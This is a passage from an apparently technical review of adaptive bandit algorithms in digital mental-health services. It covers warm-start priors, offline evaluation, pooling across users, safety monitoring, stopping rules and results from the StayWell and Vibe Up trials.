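Building a prior from clinicians' judgement means turning "this probably won't help" into numbers. *AutoElicit* (2024) notes that a good prior reduces the data a model needs, but that eliciting one takes a lot of work and requires experts trained in the process. In the invented service, two questions per message would be enough: what share of users will it help, and how surprised would you be if it beat the standard message? A real service with seven messages and three risk states would need 21 pairs of answers, and more if the time of day mattered.

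Published examples of live mental-health systems that start from clinicians' numerical estimates seem to be rare. Systems for physical activity more often take their starting numbers from an earlier trial. ADAPT, a nine-month physical activity trial due to begin in autumn 2026, combines both sources. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes its algorithm, which will decide twice a day, six days a week, whether to send each of 75 people an activity suggestion. The algorithm aims to improve how they feel about being active, which a weekly survey measures.

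In ADAPT, experts supply a diagram of causes, and an earlier trial supplies the starting numbers for the prior. In the diagram, a suggestion leads to better feelings about activity, but too many suggestions make the app seem useless, which leads to worse feelings a week or more later. The diagram also determines which few measurements the algorithm tracks. This division looks sensible, since a clinician is more likely to know that too many suggestions wear people down than to know by how much. The algorithm sends suggestions with probability 0.5 in the first week and then keeps the probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so the prior can't rule out either sending or withholding a suggestion.

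ADAPT's fixed burden model would worry a mental-health service. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the earlier trial and don't update it, because the data on burden are so sparse. New surveys will update the estimate of how useful each person finds the app, but not the model of what makes it seem useless. If people in the new trial tire of suggestions in a different way, the algorithm will keep using the old pattern.

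### Learning from records

Earlier data can also show how well a complete policy would have done. In *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions*, Ameko, Boukhechba and colleagues (2020) did this for emotion regulation, the things people do to manage their feelings, such as distracting themselves or seeking comfort. They recruited 114 people with marked social anxiety. Six times a day for five weeks, participants were prompted to report what they had tried and rate how well it had worked from 0 to 10. The analysis covers 110 people, ten strategies and 6,259 records, and counts a record as a success if its rating was above the overall average.

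The difficulty is that each record shows the result of only one strategy. Consider 100 similar evenings on which a proposed policy would recommend a breathing exercise. On 20 of them the person did the exercise, and it helped 14 times. There are three common ways to estimate how the policy would have done on all 100:

- The direct method fits a model that predicts success from the situation and the strategy. If the model predicts 50%, the estimate is 50%, however wrong the model is.
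- Inverse propensity weighting is the kind of reweighting that COPTIMIST uses. People chose the exercise on a fifth of the evenings, so each success counts five times, which gives 70 out of 100.
- The doubly robust method starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors.

For a policy $\pi$ that recommends one strategy in each situation, the doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[\hat r(x_i,\pi(x_i))+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{\hat p_i}\bigl(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

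where $x_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ the strategy the person used, $r_i$ the result, $\hat r$ the model's prediction and $\hat p_i$ the estimated probability of the person's choice. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the person used the recommended strategy and 0 otherwise. In the example, 14 successes exceed the prediction by 0.5 each and 6 failures fall short by 0.5, which leaves a surplus of 4. Dividing by 0.2 and spreading the result over 100 evenings adds 20 points, so the estimate rises from 50% to 70%. If the model had predicted 70% from the start, the errors would cancel and a wrong choice probability would do no damage. The estimate goes wrong only if both the model and the probabilities are wrong.

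Ameko and colleagues' doubly robust policy scored 11.48, compared with 8.25 for participants' own choices and 8.24 for picking strategies at random. These scores are useful only for comparison, since each reward is 0 or 1 and the scores therefore can't be success rates. Some strategies were rare in certain situations, so a few records carried very large weights. Under the strictest cap on these weights, the policy's lead over participants' own choices shrank from 39% to 16% and was no longer statistically significant.

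The results are promising enough for a first policy, but nobody received its recommendations. Participants also chose their own strategies, perhaps for reasons missing from the records. If people try breathing exercises mainly when they are only a little upset, all three methods will overrate breathing exercises for people who are very upset. StayWell's random trial arm avoids this problem because the researchers know the probability of every message it sent. The ratings measure only short-term effects. Ameko and colleagues point out that watching television may ease worry about an assignment for half an hour but leave the person more anxious the next day.

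### Borrowing from other users

A new user's best source of information may be the people already using the service. With a separate model for each person, as in StayWell, the algorithm relies on its prior for a long time. With one model for everybody it learns fast, but it treats unusual people as average. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, steer between these two options by giving each user's model a shared part and a personal part:

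$$w_i=w_{\text{pop}}+u_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the set of numbers used to predict user $i$'s rewards, $w_{\text{pop}}$ is the corresponding set for the population, and $u_i$ is the user's deviation from it. The algorithm estimates from the data how much people differ. The more they differ, the more weight it gives to the individual's data relative to the group's.

In the simplest case, a user's own average gets a weight of $n/(n+\sigma^2/\tau^2)$ after $n$ ratings, where $\sigma$ is the noise in one rating and $\tau$ is the spread between users. With $\sigma=2$ and $\tau=0.5$ on a nine-point mood scale, the user's ratings count for 24% of the estimate after 5 daily ratings and 79% after 60.

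In simulations with 32 users per trial, IntelligentPooling had 26% lower regret than existing methods. One scenario had two hidden groups of users, one that did best with suggestions 75% of the time and another that did best with them 25% of the time. IntelligentPooling sent suggestions to these groups 59% and 36% of the time, while a single model for everyone sent them at nearly the same rate to both, 49% and 46%. The single model did very well when users were alike.

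Tomkins and colleagues then ran their algorithm for 10 people in a 90-day trial of HeartSteps, the walking app. The algorithm started with a prior from an earlier HeartSteps trial and 107 data points from the first 10 participants in the new one. The pilot showed that the system worked reliably, but it was too small to show that users benefited. When they refitted the data with a separate model for each person, the estimates hardly moved from the prior, so whoever sets the prior largely decides what users like these receive.

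Pooling can hurt someone who responds badly to what helps most people. With the same numbers, suppose a confronting exercise raises mood by 0.5 points on average but lowers one user's mood by 0.5. She would have to do the exercise about 16 times before the pooled estimate of its effect on her fell to zero. This is partly because ratings are noisy. Even if the estimate used her ratings alone, 16 of them would leave real doubt about whether the exercise was harming her.

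In *RoME*, Huch, Shi and colleagues offer a partial remedy by also linking similar users, so that data from similar people count for more. In their most realistic simulation, RoME beat each competing method in at least 48 of 50 runs, though the simulation assumed that the designers already knew which users were similar. Using records from 108 people in cardiac rehabilitation, they estimate that RoME would have raised step counts by 3.5%. A support service could link users by severity, so that it relies mostly on data from other distressed users when responding to a distressed user. This would help only if the service had enough distressed users.

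### Simulated users

A simulator lets an algorithm make its early mistakes without affecting real users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems*, built one from about 406,000 runs that more than 10,000 Dutch users had recorded in a fitness app, together with weather records and psychological theories of memory and motivation. Their algorithm learned when to send up to 14 reminders a week. After 100 simulated weeks, it was still using up its reminders early in each week. By week 16,000, equivalent to about 300 years for one person, it saved them for good running weather and avoided sending them to people who had just run.

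The simulator contains only the effects its builders put in. The running records don't show how anyone responded to a reminder, so Wang and colleagues took this part from theory. In their model, a reminder brings running to mind, and the memory then fades. The simulated runner has no variable for irritation and can't delete the app, so the weekly limit had to come from outside the model. An algorithm trained on simulated depressed users would likewise learn nothing about rumination or shame unless someone had modelled them. ADAPT's simulator does better in this respect because it includes burden, with numbers from the earlier trial. Simulators seem most useful for rejecting algorithms that fail even under favourable assumptions.

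### Language models as stand-ins

Designers without data can use a language model to simulate the user. Albers and colleagues had five open-weight models predict the reward and the user's next state from a description of the user's current state and an action. They trained policies on 500 of these predictions per action and tested them in simulations built from real data. All the policies beat either the worst possible policy or a random one, depending on the study. In 1 of the 20 combinations of model and study, the policy matched the best policy learned from real data.

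The study on mental well-being gave weaker results. It used 5,199 real records of people who received one of four coping challenges, and only one of the five models produced a policy that beat rotating the challenges without learning what worked. However, the description of the user included only tiredness, a count of completed challenges, and whether the person had completed the previous day's challenge.

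Across the four studies, between 40 and 200 real observations per action were enough to give more accurate estimates than any of the language models. Generating more than about 200 answers per action hardly improved the models' estimates, which suggests that their errors are systematic. A prior from a language model should therefore probably count for fewer than 40 observations. The models also gave different answers when Albers and colleagues reworded the question, so a designer should average over several wordings.

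Human raters did about as well as the best language models, but they were students and volunteers, not clinicians. Real data worked better than both, so there was room for improvement. Albers and colleagues doubt that newer models would do much better, because the best ones already match the raters, but that isn't convincing given this room for improvement. The five models are also far behind those available in 2026. The study doesn't show whether a stronger model, or an experienced therapist, would predict a depressed person's reactions better.

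### The people missing from the data

The most serious objection to warm starts is that the earlier data often come from milder cases. Taher and colleagues found that studies often exclude high-risk groups for safety, so a prior from such studies is least reliable for the people a mistake would hurt most.

The difference can matter even within one study. Ameko and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had raised social anxiety. Even so, the study's model predicted that strategies would work less well for the more anxious participants. A service that applied the average to its most anxious users would at first overestimate how well the strategies would work for them.

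Suppose an earlier trial gave a message to 100 people with mild symptoms and helped 70. The message helps only 30% of severely distressed people, while the standard message helps 60% of them. If the service gives the trial full weight, about 33 severely distressed users have to receive the message before its estimated success rate falls to 60%. A small service may not see that many in a year. Counting each trial participant as a tenth of a person cuts the number to about four, but the first severely distressed user would still get the message with probability 0.77, because the discount leaves the initial estimate at 70%.

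So the designer should lower the average for this group as well as the weight. If clinicians judged that the message would help about half of severely distressed people, and the service gave this judgement the weight of 10 observations, the first such user would get the message with probability 0.27. Clinicians can add most here because they treat people whom trials leave out, while simulators and pooled models have the same gaps as their data. Their judgement could still be wrong, and with so few users in the group, the service would take a long time to detect the error.

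Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If none of 200 trial participants had a crisis after receiving a message, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. That limit applies only to people like those in the trial, so the trial sets no upper limit for people at higher risk than the participants.

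## How would anyone notice that exploration is doing harm?

An exploring system collects data after every message, but its reward can miss much of the harm in mental health. The reward can reveal harm that is common, appears before the rating and doesn't stop people from replying. If a message does this kind of harm, its ratings should fall, and the algorithm should choose it less often.

### Why the reward is a poor alarm

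StayWell asked users to rate their mood three hours after each tip. If a tip about relationships led to an argument with a partner that night, the harm would first appear in the next day's rating, after another tip had been sent. StayWell's model took the previous message into account, but a decline over several weeks would be spread across every category the user had received, so no category would look especially bad.

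A user who already rates her mood 1, the lowest rating on the scale, also can't give a lower number if a message makes her suicidal. Clicks may be even less informative, because a frightened user might open more links than a calm one.

StayWell's users answered 77% of the mood prompts on average, so some ratings are missing. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues found that people in the control arm, who got the prompts without tips, answered 81%, while those in the adaptive arm answered 74%. The tips probably discouraged some people from replying, so the gaps in the algorithm's data probably depend partly on what it sent.

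It is less clear whether people stop responding because they feel worse. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* draws on interviews about repeated phone surveys of suicidal thoughts, and concludes that people are likely not to respond during a suicidal crisis. Some lose the self-control they need to answer, and others don't want anyone to interfere with a plan. In *Acceptability and Feasibility of a Smartphone-Based Real-Time Assessment of Suicide*, one participant described swiping notifications away by reflex when in a bad mood.

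By contrast, *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* found that earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict which prompts participants missed. The participants were outpatients starting psychotherapy in Germany, and they answered 85% of prompts over a week. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, two thirds of 58 participants said they had missed prompts because they were busy.

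These findings are compatible, because if most missed prompts have ordinary causes, a few missed during crises will hardly affect the statistics. The German analysis also included only the suicidal thoughts that people reported, so it couldn't count any they had while ignoring the phone.

How a trial counts missing participants can change its safety result. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a depression trial in which nobody who completed it got significantly worse. Counting missing participants as worse raised the deterioration rate to 11% (four people) in the treatment group and left it at zero in the control group.

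Much larger gaps in outcome data are common. In *Wish You Were Here*, Karin, Dear and colleagues (2018) found that 17% of 820 people who had web-based therapy for depression had no outcome data after treatment. In *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, Karin, Crane and colleagues (2021) found that the figure was 36% among 6,701 people in routine care.

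*Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* has adverse-event data for only 40% of the app group and 59% of the control group. Among those people, 22.7% of app users and 24.4% of controls reported suicidal thoughts. Depending on how many of the 312 missing app users and 215 missing controls had suicidal thoughts, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 69% in the app group and from 14% to 56% in the control group. The extremes are very unlikely, but concluding that the groups had similar rates requires an assumption about the missing people.

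### What StayWell's records can and can't show

StayWell's symptom results leave out a quarter of the people who enrolled. Of 1,272 people, 54 left by texting "Stop". The researchers removed another 97 because a coding error had kept them from receiving the algorithm's messages as intended. A further 172 are missing from the before-and-after comparison of symptoms, which leaves 949.

The people who texted "Stop" may have been bored, or they may be the people the messages upset most. To find out, a service would have to count departures in each trial arm, look at what people received in the days before they left, and ask some of them why they left. The 97 people affected by the coding error make up about a fifth of the adaptive arm. Leaving them out makes sense when estimating how well the algorithm works, but a safety analysis should start with them.

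StayWell also emailed staff when a reply contained a keyword from a list that included "kill", "die", "suicide", "bridge", "harm", "hurt" and "gun", with Spanish equivalents. Of the 20 alerts, 19 were false. The system matched keywords inside other words, such as "kill" in "skills" and "die" in "San Diego", and it flagged a user whose back hurt. The remaining alert came from the user who wrote that they might as well die. Staff reviewed alerts within 24 hours, which is reasonable for a research team but slow for a suicidal crisis.

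Matching whole words would have prevented some of the false alarms. A more serious problem is that the log can't show how many worrying replies the list missed. For example, "I can't do this any more" doesn't trigger an alert. One real alert among 1,121 people with an average depression score of about 11 seems low, given that more than a fifth of the people with data in the app trial above reported suicidal thoughts. StayWell's depression questionnaire couldn't have caught missed cases either, because the eight-item version leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts.

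Staff could estimate how many worrying replies the alerts miss by reading a random sample of the replies that triggered no alert. If they read 300 and found nothing worrying, up to 1% of such replies could still be worrying.

### What zero events can rule out

That 1% comes from the rule of three. If an event has probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the event's rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

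$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A service needs about 3,000 uses of a message without a severe reaction before it can rule out that such reactions occur in more than 1 in 1,000 uses.

In StayWell's random arm, 377 users received each category of tip about eight times, for a total of roughly 3,100 uses per category. But each category contained about 32 different tips, so a single tip was sent only about 100 times. Even if no severe event followed any of those, the upper limit on its risk would still be about 3%. The uses also aren't fully independent, because the same people received each category repeatedly. If a category is dangerous only for certain people, sending it to the same person eight times provides little more information than sending it once, and the limit for the category is then closer to 3/377, or 0.8% of people.

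An efficient learning algorithm collects even less evidence about harm. In the invented service, Thompson sampling gives the worse message to about 35 of the first 1,000 users. If none of them had a crisis, a crisis rate of 8% would still be plausible. The algorithm stops sending the message because it doesn't help, before anyone can tell whether it is also dangerous.

The rule assumes that someone would have noticed every event. If monitoring catches only half of them, it takes 6,000 uses to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

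A service with many vulnerable users will almost always see some severe events, so it also needs a comparison group. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* pooled trials with 3,805 participants and found clinically significant deterioration in 5.8% of those who got the therapy and 9.1% of those in control groups. Someone who saw only the 5.8% figure might conclude that the therapy had harmed one person in 17.

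Comparing rare events takes far more people. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 requires about 23,500 people in each group. Few services could run a comparison that large for a single message, so staff also have to examine individual cases.

### What counts as an adverse event

These counts depend on what the service records as an event. Drug trials generally define a serious adverse event as one that leads to death, disability, hospitalisation or a birth defect. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps* is an August 2026 protocol for a trial of apps that provide educational videos. It still defines an adverse event as something that happens to a participant after a "medicinal intervention".

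In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024) asked 20 experts over three rounds how to adapt these definitions, and kept the proposals that at least 80% supported. The panel wanted serious events to include suicide attempts, increases in self-harm or harm to others, and seizures caused by flashing screens, even if nobody goes to hospital. It also wanted to include any harm that lasts longer than six months, which a 60-day programme could detect only by following people up long after it ended. Half of the experts opposed counting a panic attack as serious, and 61% opposed counting trauma-related flashbacks.

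The panel agreed that short-term distress from facing painful material isn't an adverse event, but that services should monitor it. This makes sense in therapy, where a patient agrees to face a fear for a reason the therapist has explained. It fits exploration less well, because the algorithm may have sent the upsetting exercise partly to collect data on its effects. Short-term distress is also likely to be the earliest sign that a message is bad. A service that explores should record this distress for every action, whether or not it calls it an adverse event.

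Arnautovska and Milton (2025) object in *The era of digital mental health interventions* that the panel over-represented academics and lacked the perspectives of patients and carers. They also warn against holding digital programmes to stricter standards than drugs, which can carry a higher risk of serious events.

Without an accepted classification scheme, research teams make their own. *Developing a process for assessing the safety* describes how the team behind the mental-health app STOP built one from a quick literature review and expert advice before a trial with 273 people. *The impact of mobile health interventions on patients with schizophrenia* tried to sort events into psychiatric, physical and technology-related ones, but most of the original studies didn't give enough detail.

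Many studies barely check for harm. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of self-guided programmes for young people. Only 12 described how they assessed adverse events, and 8 reported them as an outcome. In a 2023 review by Taher and colleagues, seven studies reported no adverse events, yet in two of them, some participants got worse or developed new symptoms, including a sustained increase in mania.

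Researchers can find more harm if they ask about it. In one trial in the same review, 11 of the 42 people with schizophrenia who used the EMPOWER app had adverse events related to it, ranging from worry about a lost phone to a brief hospital admission.

### Watching the software

Software faults can also harm people, whatever the algorithm has learned. Trella and colleagues use the term "algorithm fidelity" for two requirements: the algorithm has to safeguard participants, and its data have to remain useful for research. They built a monitoring system around these requirements for Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial. It works roughly like this:

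1. Before launch, the team sets limits on how many prompts a person may get and decides what the system will do if a component fails.
2. Every morning, the algorithm chooses that day's prompts and a backup schedule for the following 69 days, which the app stores. If the app can't reach the server, it uses the latest stored schedule. If the algorithm can't build a schedule, the system sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5.
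3. If incoming data are missing or corrupted, the algorithm stores what it has but doesn't update its policy with it.
4. The software sorts faults into three levels. Red faults affect participants' experience or the usefulness of the data, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green ones only need a note for later analysis. Red and yellow faults trigger an email to the developers.
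5. Staff check a dashboard every day and contact the engineers if someone has had too many or too few prompts.

In *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) report faults in Oralytics, which had 79 participants, and in MiWaves, a 30-day trial of an app to help 122 young adults reduce their cannabis use. The faults were more mundane than an unreasonable number of prompts, which neither trial ever detected.

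In Oralytics, the algorithm crashed twice and lost its database connection three times, for reasons the team had not yet found. As more people joined, its requests for data exceeded a limit and returned nothing. Staff also once noticed that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program hadn't waited long enough for its output and had sent blank schedules to some phones.

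In MiWaves, the server ran low on memory twice, which crashed the algorithm. When participants travelled to another time zone and missed a survey, the system could lose track of their time of day. On the first day, the trial team removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list of participants stayed the same, and the algorithm assigned some people treatments meant for others.

The fallbacks mostly kept prompts going out, but the same faults could be much more serious in mental health. The MiWaves team rated the mix-up between participants yellow and fixed it within a day. In a service whose menu depends on each user's risk, that fault could send a suicidal user an exercise chosen for a calm one, so it should be rated red. The Oralytics team fixed the blank schedules on the next business day, but with that response time, a fault on Friday night could last until Monday.

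Ignoring missing data is sensible for learning, but none of the checks in either trial would have detected that a participant was getting worse.

### Checking on the person

To detect harm from exploration, the service needs a symptom measure that the algorithm isn't trying to improve. *Cognitive–behavioural therapy smartphone app for low mood and worry management*, a protocol for a trial with female veterans, sets out a rule that a program could apply automatically. The rule flags an adverse event if a participant reports suicidal thoughts on more than half the days after previously reporting fewer, or if her depression score rises from mild or moderate to severe. However, the trial applies the rule only at weeks 6 and 10, when a daily system would already have made dozens of choices. Someone who starts in the severe range also can't trigger the depression-score condition.

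Weekly questions would be faster, but they could make some users feel worse. In the study of 58 people above, 22% said their mood had worsened after the phone surveys, and the same number said it had improved. A short weekly questionnaire, with a longer one only if the answers look worrying, seems a reasonable compromise.

Exploration helps staff notice harm in one respect, because they can compare the symptoms of people who happened to receive more of one message with those of people who received less of it.

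People who stop replying need a separate rule. *Effectiveness and Feasibility of Self-Monitoring for Weight Management*, a protocol for a trial in people with mental disorders, requires an immediate welfare check if a very active user suddenly stops logging. But a safety officer reviews the usage data only monthly, so unless software detects the pattern earlier, the check may come weeks after the last entry.

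A service can't phone everyone who misses a prompt, because at StayWell's response rate 1,000 users would miss about 230 prompts a day. Comparing each user with her own habits makes more sense. If missed prompts were independent, someone who usually answers 95% of them would miss a given three in a row about one time in 8,000, and someone who answers half would do so one time in eight. Real misses cluster, because people go on holiday and lose their phones, so there would be more false alarms than this.

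People who text "Stop" are harder to follow up because they have asked to be left alone. A service could ask people at enrolment whether a staff member may contact them once if they leave. It should then count every departure against the messages that came before it, even if the person never answers.

### When to withdraw a message

The team has to decide in advance what evidence will make it stop sending a message. Suppose a severe event follows about 1 in 1,000 messages even when the message does no harm, and the rule suspends any message that reaches three severe events within its first 500 uses. The rule then has about a 1.4% chance of suspending a harmless message and about an 88% chance of suspending one that raises the rate to 1 in 100.

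A stricter rule would suspend a message after its first severe event. A harmless message would have a 39% chance of triggering this rule over 500 uses. That false alarm rate would be far too high for ending a drug trial, but the stricter rule is probably better here because pausing one of 192 messages while a clinician reads the case would barely affect other users.

Staff can apply either rule every day, since it only counts events. But testing average mood repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, to about 14% over five looks at the data if each has a 5% false-alarm rate. Stopping tests such as O'Brien–Fleming correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at the early looks.

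These tests can still miss harm to a minority. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and one safety check halfway through. When the treatment harmed a tenth of the participants by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the O'Brien–Fleming test stopped the trial less than 20% of the time. Averaged over all participants, the harm was only a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to detect reliably with the 1,000 people at the halfway check. The same test on only the 100 or so people in the harmed group would stop the trial almost every time.

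Their method, CLASH, doesn't require researchers to identify the harmed group in advance. It uses participants' characteristics to estimate how likely the treatment is to harm each of them, then gives more weight to those at higher risk. This works only if the trial recorded the relevant characteristics. Adam and colleagues also designed it for trials with equal random assignment, whereas a bandit keeps changing its assignment probabilities. A support service could start more simply by applying its stopping rule separately in each risk state and barring the message only in the states where it does harm.

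### Who can freeze the system

In Oralytics, staff who noticed a problem with the number of prompts contacted the engineers. In a mental-health service, a clinician should be able to stop the algorithm directly, at any hour, without first showing that it caused the harm.

As well as freezing the learning, the clinician needs to be able to remove a message and to replace all random choices with a fixed schedule that clinicians have approved. A frozen Thompson sampling algorithm would keep using its last policy, as the MiWaves algorithm did when an update failed. If it had been sending a harmful message with probability 0.79, it would continue to do so.

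The freeze has to reach users' phones as well. If a phone loses contact with the server, a backup schedule like the one in Oralytics could deliver a message weeks after a clinician withdrew it. In mental health, stored schedules should expire within a day or so and contain only messages that would be acceptable in any risk state.

A clinician may need to stop the system for one person rather than for everyone. The weight-management protocol ends the digital programme for anyone whose psychiatric symptom score rises by more than 20%, or who develops disordered eating or delusions about the technology.

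Before restarting the algorithm, the team has to decide what to do with its earlier data. Suppose a harmful message had good ratings because the people it upset stopped replying. In a model that estimates all messages together, those ratings may also have distorted the estimates for other messages, so removing the message wouldn't fully correct them. The team would have to correct or exclude the faulty data and then re-estimate the model. Oralytics saved its states, actions, rewards, probabilities and code versions, which makes this possible.

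## What happened when learning algorithms were tried on people with depression, anxiety or distress?

In four trials, a learning algorithm chose what people with depression, anxiety or distress received. Three compared the algorithm's choices with random ones: StayWell, the Mental Health America text messages, and DIAMANTE, a walking programme for people with diabetes and depressive symptoms. In the fourth, Vibe Up, the algorithm decided how many Australian students would test each of four phone programmes, so the trial gives more evidence about the programmes than about the algorithm.

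### A separate model for each StayWell user

StayWell had 378 people in its adaptive arm, 377 in its random arm and 366 in its control arm, which got mood prompts without tips. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues measured depression (0 to 24) and anxiety (0 to 21) before and after the 60 days. The scores below cover the 949 people who completed both surveys.

| Arm | Depression, start | Depression, end | Anxiety, start | Anxiety, end |
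|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 11.52 | 8.38 | 10.56 | 7.62 |
| Random | 10.89 | 8.39 | 9.81 | 7.71 |
| Control | 10.91 | 8.25 | 9.95 | 7.77 |

Scores fell most in the adaptive arm, but the differences between arms were not statistically significant (p = 0.23 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). The adaptive arm started with the highest scores, and all three arms ended with nearly the same scores. People who start with higher scores tend to improve more whatever treatment they receive, so the higher starting scores probably explain part of the adaptive arm's larger drop.

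The improvement in every arm is hard to interpret. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that rating one's mood every day may itself be a treatment. But people often join a mental-health study when they feel unusually bad and then recover somewhat on their own. Every arm of StayWell received messages, so the study can't separate these explanations.

After seeing these results, the researchers split the sample by starting symptoms. Among the 403 people with depression scores below 10, those in the adaptive arm improved by 1.18 points more than those in the random arm. Among the 546 people with higher scores, who needed help more, the arms didn't differ. The benefit in the lower-scoring group was the only significant result in four such tests, and chance alone would produce at least one up to 19% of the time.

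The algorithm's choices also looked much like random ones. In both the random and adaptive arms, users received each type of tip about eight times on average, and nobody received any one type more than 18 times. If the algorithm had found that some users did best with exercise tips and acted on it, some of them should have received 30 or more. These counts don't show the greater variation that Arévalo Avalos and colleagues see in the adaptive arm. The algorithm may still have personalised the time of day.

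The algorithm had little chance of learning more because it used a separate model for each person. At the adaptive arm's response rate, a user supplied about 44 ratings, or roughly six for each of the seven options. If a person's ratings vary by 1.5 points from day to day, a comparison between two options is uncertain by about 1.7 points in either direction. The average effects in the random arm were much smaller than that. Some people may respond much more strongly than average, but the algorithm could find only very large effects in 60 days. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues say that pooling data across users might have worked better.

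Researchers had expected this kind of system to have a much larger effect. In *A Text Messaging Intervention for Coping With Social Distancing During COVID-19*, Figueroa, Hernandez-Ramos and colleagues (2021) planned an earlier version of the trial, which compared messages chosen by a learning algorithm with messages chosen at random. They assumed a difference of half a standard deviation and calculated that 128 people would be enough to detect it. In the later trial, the difference in depression between the adaptive and random arms was about 0.13 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take around 900 people per arm.

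The adaptive arm is the largest of the three, even though the team removed 97 people from it after a coding error. With equal randomisation, it should have ended up much smaller than the others. The paper also reports past use of mental-health services for all 378 people in the adaptive arm, but for only 196 in the control arm and 142 in the random arm. Both facts would make sense if the team had enrolled replacements in the adaptive arm later, after adding this question to the survey. The paper doesn't report whether this happened. If it did, the arms differed in when people joined as well as in what they received, and the comparison between them is weaker than a fully randomised one.

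The earlier protocol included a check about every two months that the random assignment of messages was working. If the later trial kept that schedule, a fault could have gone unnoticed for a user's entire 60-day programme.

### Choosing a programme for distressed students

Vibe Up tested larger actions, in the form of three self-guided phone programmes that each lasted two weeks. In *Brief Digital Interventions for Psychological Distress*, Newby, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the programmes, which taught mindfulness, encouraged physical activity or taught sleep hygiene (habits that help people sleep). Students in the control arm recorded their mood twice a day.

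To join, students needed a score that suggested at least a mild mental disorder. The team excluded those who couldn't exercise safely or who reported psychosis, bipolar disorder or a high level of suicidal thoughts, but milder suicidal thoughts didn't rule anyone out.

The trial consisted of 12 successive mini-trials between November 2021 and February 2023, with new students in each. The reward was the fall in a student's score on a distress questionnaire that runs from 0 to 126. This is closer to what a clinician cares about than a click or a helpfulness rating, but it takes two weeks to arrive. Huckvale, Hoon and colleagues (2023), in *Protocol for a bandit-based response adaptive trial*, describe the algorithm, a contextual form of UCB:

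1. In the first mini-trial, each of the four arms gets a quarter of the students.
2. A statistical model then estimates how much each arm reduces distress at each starting score. It assumes that students with similar scores respond similarly.
3. The algorithm adds an optimism bonus to each estimate and gives each new student the arm with the highest total.
4. When the mini-trial ends, the model takes in the new results.

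No arm was guaranteed a minimum share of students. If the mini-trials were about equal in size, the control arm got about 27 students in the first and about six in each of the others, for a total of 93 out of 1,282. The table shows how many students of each severity the algorithm assigned to each arm and how far their distress fell on average. Newby and colleagues classed 494 students as mildly, 439 as moderately and 349 as severely distressed. The moderate group's numbers per arm follow by subtraction.

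| Arm | Mild: students, fall | Moderate: students, fall | Severe: students, fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 161, 8.2 | 65, 10.8 | 79, 16.6 |
| Mindfulness | 72, 6.1 | 201, 12.1 | 180, 14.5 |
| Sleep hygiene | 224, 7.3 | 146, 9.8 | 61, 7.6 |
| Control | 37, 0.6 | 27, 3.0 | 29, 4.4 |

For severely distressed students, physical activity beat the control by 0.62 standard deviations and mindfulness beat it by 0.53. Both also beat sleep hygiene, by 0.50 and 0.41 respectively. For mildly distressed students, physical activity and sleep hygiene beat the control, by 0.58 and 0.47 respectively. For moderately distressed students, no difference met the trial's threshold for significance.

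These are respectable effects for two-week programmes, though the students knew which programme they were in and rated their own distress. The results also leave out 112 of the 1,394 students the algorithm assigned, because they didn't complete the final questionnaire. Only about half completed the follow-up at week 12.

The algorithm did not find the best programme for each severity group, so the trial ran all 12 mini-trials instead of stopping early. In the severe group, the algorithm assigned more than twice as many students to mindfulness as to physical activity, although physical activity did slightly better. In the mild group, it favoured sleep hygiene, although physical activity again did slightly better. Both differences in outcome are small enough to be due to chance, so the algorithm's choices may not have been wrong.

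Newby and colleagues say that students benefited more than they would have in a standard trial, because fewer of them were assigned to the less effective arms. By a rough calculation from the table, distress fell by about 9.8 points on average with the algorithm's allocation, compared with about 8.1 if students had been divided equally among all four arms. But dividing them equally among the three programmes, with no control arm, would have reduced distress by about 10.0 points. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from putting fewer students in the control arm, which can be done without a learning algorithm.

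Under an odd rule in the protocol, the trial would have stopped assigning a programme to a severity group if that programme had clearly won there, in order to find out which of the others was second best. Later students in that group would have waited two weeks for the programme with the strongest evidence. The rule never took effect because no programme won, and all students got access to every programme after their two weeks.

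### What adaptive allocation does to statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference that really exists. It falls when one of the groups is small, because the uncertainty in a comparison between two groups is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

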